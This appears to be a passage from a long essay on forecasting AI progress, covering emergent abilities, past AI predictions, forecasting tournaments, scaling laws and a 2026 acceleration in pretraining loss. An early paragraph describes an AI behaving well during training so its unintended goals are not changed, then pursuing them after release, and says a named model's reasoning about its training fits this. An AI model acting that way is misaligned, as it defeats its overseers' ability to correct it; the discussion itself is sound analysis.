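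He dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If breaks in the trend are becoming more frequent, someone who trusts trends should expect more breaks, and so has a reason not to rely on extrapolation alone. Four dates are weak evidence of a trend, and he concedes that his list probably suffers from selection and recency effects, but he offers to bet on more transitions anyway.

Forecasters then need to reason from something besides current systems. One option is to compare AI with humans, which suggests that future systems will plan over months and learn a subject from one textbook. But the comparison can also lead people to assume that AI will resemble us in other ways. Steinhardt's third reference point is the thought experiment, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do. If it had goals its trainers did not intend, it might behave well throughout training so that nobody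 would change those goals, and then pursue them after release. Steinhardt at first found this idea crazy. On reflection, he decided that he had doubted it mostly because AI at the time lacked abilities, such as long-term planning, that could emerge later.

Even so, he expects only something "kind of like" the story to happen, with many details different. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training fits that description fairly well. A thought experiment that predicts the right kind of behaviour but the wrong motive is still useful for deciding what to test.

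In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns weights to the sources he uses to predict future systems: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments, and only 0.3 for humans, because they are a single example. He thinks it would also be defensible to give thought experiments twice the weight of current machine learning, but not to use a 5 to 1 ratio in either direction. When a hypothesis comes from one of the three main sources and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he expects the other two to end up supporting it at least 30% of the time. One commenter objected that the weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others.

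Another commenter made the more serious objection that every transition on Steinhardt's list was discovered through experiments, and that he had not shown that philosophers predicted any of them. Steinhardt answered that he was claiming only that the two approaches have different strengths, not that philosophy predicts better. That is reasonable, but it means the list shows a weakness in extrapolation, not a strength in theory. His better evidence is a case where the idealised picture was right about something. Optimising a system for likely text does not in itself favour truthfulness, and researchers found in 2021 that language models do repeat common falsehoods.

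### Are emergent abilities real?

Steinhardt's argument also assumes that the transitions are real. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, its expected score is q¹⁰. That is 0.1% when q is 0.5, 11% when q is 0.8 and 90% when q is 0.99. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps they examined in arithmetic mostly became smooth curves.

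However, the harsh score is often the one people care about. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and an AI that completes 90% of the steps in a research project may produce nothing useful. The harsh score still jumps, but a smooth curve underneath can make the jump predictable, just as taking the reciprocal turns a soaring neutron count into a straight line. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used this approach to predict the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power.

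Other jumps remain even when researchers change the metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. This held for smooth metrics too. METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so models may now reach such thresholds sooner than older trends implied. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that small models that differed only in their random starting points either learned a skill or failed to. The chance of success changed gradually with size, but any one series of increasingly large models could show a sudden leap.

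So only some emergent abilities are products of the metric. Forecasters can't predict from these findings how large the next jump will be, and Thorstad notes that inferring superintelligence from sharp jumps on particular tasks would take a further argument.

A method that Charlie Snell and colleagues published in 2024 may be the closest thing AI researchers have to Fermi's trial piles. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear at a smaller size than usual. They then used this shift to predict when the ability would appear in larger models without the extra training. In some cases the predictions were right for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method requires researchers to know which ability they are looking for and to have a test for it.

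## How past predictions of AI capabilities turned out

People have been predicting AI since the 1950s, long enough to compare prediction methods by their results. Experts have been bad at predicting dates. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI had compiled by searching the literature online. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

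Among predicted dates for AI up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If the experts' dates were normally distributed, two experts picked at random would disagree by about 29 years on average. The dates did not converge over time. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

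Someone who always predicts advanced AI in "about 20 years" will be right once. Forecasters who said this around 2006 were predicting it for about now. If Amodei is right about the next few years, some of them will look prescient, even though their methods were no better than those of people who said the same thing in 1970.

Two groups' predictions can be equally spread out around different dates, so the similar spreads do not prove that experts and non-experts are equally accurate. But there are general reasons to expect little accuracy from experts here. Research on expert performance suggests that people judge well when a task is repetitive, can be broken into parts and, above all, lets them soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting when AI will arrive has almost none of these advantages.

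*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers' collective forecasts moved in opposite directions between surveys in 2016 and 2019. The date by which they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while their date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Both changes could be right if the last few human abilities are much harder to automate than the rest, but it seems at least as likely that the respondents did not check their answers for consistency.

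### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

In 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month workshop at Dartmouth for ten people. The four included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

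Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth prediction would have seemed the most reliable AI prediction of its day. The organisers knew more about computers than almost anyone, had broken the problem into parts and had a record of solving hard problems by building simple models. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so nobody had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. But Rochester's computer had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was implicitly assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

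In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that the tasks on the Dartmouth list were still unfinished, and that few such plausible predictions had ever been so wrong. That verdict needs revising by late 2026, because machines now use language fluently, solve problems that people had failed to solve, and do part of the work of building their successors. The Dartmouth organisers still underestimated the time needed by a factor of several hundred, and they were also wrong about the method. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody ever described English that precisely. Developers instead trained networks to predict enormous amounts of text, and they still can't fully explain how the resulting models work.

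A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of the Dartmouth analysis, suggests treating the proposal as a project estimate, since it specified the work, staff and schedule. Estimates for ambitious research projects are usually too low, often because planners start from the available budget and deadline. Anyone comparing Dartmouth with other such projects, rather than with its organisers' earlier successes, would have expected it to overrun, but not by decades.

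Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the optimism about AI in 1965 would fade. In *Alchemy and AI*, a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation that year, he compared AI research to alchemy and noted that the field kept repeating a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that nobody could write down rules for a computer to understand language or recognise objects, because people resolve the ambiguity of language from context and recognise objects through processes they are not conscious of.

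Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient. Dreyfus overreached when he suggested that the difficulties meant digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. This has become more obvious since 2014, as language models running on digital computers now routinely resolve ambiguity from context. He was right that hand-written rules would fail, and for the right reasons, but he did not imagine that a computer might learn the unconscious part from examples. He argued against AI by ruling out alternatives and missed one, which is the problem of unconceived alternatives that Stanford found in the history of science.

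Dreyfus and the Dartmouth organisers both assumed that a machine would be intelligent only if people could spell out what intelligence consists of. The organisers thought people could do this, and Dreyfus disagreed. Both were reasoning about machines that follow explicitly programmed rules, but today's most capable AI systems largely learn their abilities from data.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied mainly on trends in computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in enough detail for others to check. Armstrong and colleagues recruited volunteers to assess 172 of his statements, and the volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42% of 531 assessments. That is a respectable score for specific claims about technology ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded far-fetched in 1999. Kurzweil's own grading deserves less trust, since in 2010 he counted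 86% of his predictions as correct or essentially correct.

Some of his misses now look like errors of timing. For example, he expected telephones that translate conversations to be in common use by 2009, and phones can do this now. A forecaster deserves some credit for that, but it is much easier to predict that something will happen eventually than that it will happen by 2009, and counting late predictions as correct would favour anyone who made a lot of them.

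### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguished achievements that require only grind, which people can confidently reach with enough work and resources, from those that require insight, a new idea that nobody can schedule. Their best example of grind was Moore's law, because the efforts of many engineers average out to fairly steady growth. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone could predict when somebody would prove it. They argued that if building AI was as hard as that, predicted dates for AI needed much wider error bars.

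In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a result covering 100% of the zeros in this statistical sense could leave exceptions, so the percentage doesn't measure how close mathematicians are to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded in August that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

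On 20 November, three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

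It isn't clear how much of this came from insight rather than laborious work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge himself wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Experts who read his outline could not make sense of it, so it will be some time before anyone can say what the new ideas are and where they came from.

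A large number of insights can be more predictable than any one of them. Nobody seems to have predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in November 2026, and there was no visible sign of it three months earlier. But suppose that AI systems work on 1,000 hard problems and have an independent 1% chance of solving each within a year. They will solve about ten, and usually between seven and 13, though nobody can say which. In practice the chances are not independent, because a better model raises them all, so the total is harder to predict than this calculation implies. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

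### Who expected AI to do such mathematics?

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It was the second that AI solved within about two months. In September, an OpenAI model had solved another by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before.

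Forecasters had considered this possibility a year earlier. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among the experts and 20.5% among the superforecasters.

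Dan Mayland, one of those superforecasters, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with a base rate. The seven problems had been around for an average of roughly 100 years, and mathematicians had solved one. At that rate of one solution per 700 problem-years, the chance of solving any of the remaining six within five years is about 4%. He then allowed for AI and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

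The biggest influence on Mayland was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. If so, he had the right problem in mind and his estimate was a few months early, though another company solved it first. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was information or advertising, and most of the panel evidently gave it less weight than he did or had never seen it.

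Mayland's forecast for 2027 was only 2%, and he may well be right. The question counts a problem as solved when the Clay institute declares it solved. The institute requires publication, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance by mathematicians. It announced the prize for the one earlier solution seven years after publication. So a panellist who expected AI to prove something important in 2026 could still have given a low probability for 2027, and even for 2030.

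*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, shows a similar effect. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's proof probably fails the first condition. Even so, the forecast was far too late for the event that most readers would have had in mind.

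### Tournaments and surveys since 2022

The best test of recent expert judgement is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests:

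| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. Faster progress than expected drove all four, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of a single result. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to one, would be right only if the questions were independent. Over all the questions, the difference in accuracy between the groups was small and not statistically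 significant.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Sempere's idea that surprises mostly cause delay fits these results but not the AI results.

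Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is the strongest result in favour of trend extrapolation, though the questions suited it because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

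Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 participants made predictions for 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter, and half of the participants expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The survey covered themes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. It is too early to check the scenario's central claims. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, helped to grade the survey.

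| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
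| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those in the tournament, but they covered only one year instead of three. OpenAI's o3 model also raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open, taking FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had less left to predict. The least accurate forecasts were for revenue. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years guessed about half the true figure.

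The participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats. They had paid too little attention to the other way a model could reach the high rating, which was by helping people with little training create known threats.

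Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's test results about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over that year is little evidence for either view of the following decade. Two people can agree about next year's FrontierMath score and still disagree about whether a system with that score can run a laboratory.

### Scaling laws

Kurzweil extended trends in hardware. Amodei uses AI developers' scaling laws, which describe a more specific kind of trend in a model's pretraining loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss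 of 0.76 means about 47%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. The podcast CoRecursive uses their graphs to explain why buying more chips worked so well. For computing power, C, the law has the form:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

C₀ is a constant, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05, so multiplying the computing power by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. The law implies diminishing returns. Lowering the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 requires multiplying the computing power by about 8, going from 0.9 to 0.8 requires multiplying it again by about 10, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 requires multiplying it again by about 14. If a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. Later versions of the law add a minimum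 loss that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable, and this makes the loss fall even more slowly.

Scaling laws combine the methods in this dispute. Researchers found them by measurement, as Gordon Moore found his law, and no agreed theory explains the value of α. But they relate the loss to something developers control, so developers can use them to predict the loss that a given amount of computing power, used in a given way, will produce. Scaling laws do not predict when somebody will find a better way to use that computing power.

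### The break in 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should adopt loss as a common standard, because most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

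Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI that was not in their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The scaling law above implies that the decline should have slowed.

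Extending the earlier line in February 2026 would have given a badly wrong prediction for November. The loss fell as far in nine months at the new rate as it would have in 5.3 years at the old one. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about 4.6 years, too small to count in its survey. If both rates held, the gap would reach ten years in the autumn of 2027.

The factor of seven depends partly on how one draws the earlier trend line. GPT-4 came out no more than about a year after GPT-3.5, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. At the earlier average of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Much of the earlier decline therefore seems to have come at the start, followed by a long flat stretch, and the pace in 2026 looks less unusual compared with the first drop than with the average. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026)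 concludes more cautiously that pre-training has not stopped yielding improvements, though many people had suspected it had.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the growth in computing power needed to produce the break. With α at 0.05, the earlier rate corresponds to about 1.6-fold growth a year and the later rate to about 50-fold. OpenAI can hardly have multiplied its chips by 50 in a year. The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from the one for ordinary text, and if it is 0.1, the later rate corresponds to about sevenfold growth. Even then, better methods probably account for much of the change, since they have the same effect as extra computing power. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

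Good's argument implies that AI systems that help with AI research should eventually make the curve bend. But Good didn't predict when this would happen or how large the bend would be, and Ord's growth law can't predict either without a value for the exponent. The timing also fits poorly with AI research automation as the cause. The bend came in February 2026, and a month later AI was still doing only about 1% of Anthropic's research largely on its own. The models that produced the bend must have begun training even earlier. AI may have contributed less independently, by writing code for human researchers, or people may have found a better method, so the bend isn't proof of an intelligence explosion.

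Pachocki expects AI to matter next. He thinks a rapid series of advances in this kind of training, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His prediction is theoretical, and he can see data that others can't.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a test that could have warned people not to rely on the earlier line, which is to ask whether a trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while industrial civilisation and competitive markets continued. Hanson's series of economic revolutions does less well, because a different climate or a lack of coal in Europe could have moved the dates a long way. OpenAI's line is based on the losses of 13 models, all from one company. It would have looked different if the researchers had made a few different choices,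 so nobody should have expected it to be as stable as Moore's law.

Loss was also an incomplete guide to ability. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that letting a model reason step by step before answering does not lower its loss. Yet step-by-step reasoning greatly improved models' mathematical ability, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 while loss fell slowly. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of that gain, but the survey participants, who predicted the test score directly, were almost exactly right.

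### Problems with keeping score

Several of these verdicts depend on how one reads the prediction. The Dartmouth organisers expected a "significant advance" on "one or more" of their problems. At the workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, which a generous judge could count as success. Dreyfus predicted that decent chess programs were a long way off, and whether he was right depends on what "decent" means. A program beat him in 1967, but it took another 30 years for one to beat the world champion.

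Modern predictions can be just as hard to grade. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range takes five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. Anyone with the data can check the loss, but almost any impressive result would count as a transformative capability, and OpenAI did not specify one that wouldn't.

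Precisely worded questions can still lapse or have their results misreported. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of models persuading people. OpenAI dropped the category in April, and the question lapsed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two are different because a panellist could be sure that 23% of the others would choose "rapid" and still think that rapid progress had no chance of happening.

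Hindsight distorts the grading further. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction only by what people could have known when they made it, because people tend to see past events as inevitable. Their own 2014 verdicts show how hard this is. They drew general lessons from the failure of the Dartmouth programme and the success of Dreyfus's criticism, but a reader in 2026 would be tempted to draw nearly the opposite lessons from the same two documents. Events over the next 12 years could change those lessons again.

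Which predictions people remember matters at least as much. Hassabis's prediction looks impressive because a prize problem was solved roughly when he said one might be, but heads of technology companies make many such predictions, and nobody has collected the ones that failed. A database of predictions only partly avoids this problem, because people who publish dates for AI are more likely than others to think it is coming, and undated deductions like Omohundro's are never scored.

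Tournaments choose their questions in advance, which removes much of this bias, but the questions that resolve first are about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had correlations close to zero with all the beliefs about existential risk it examined. Participants who thought AI very dangerous did about as well at short-term prediction as those who didn't. Most of the questions are still open, and the next group resolves in 2030.
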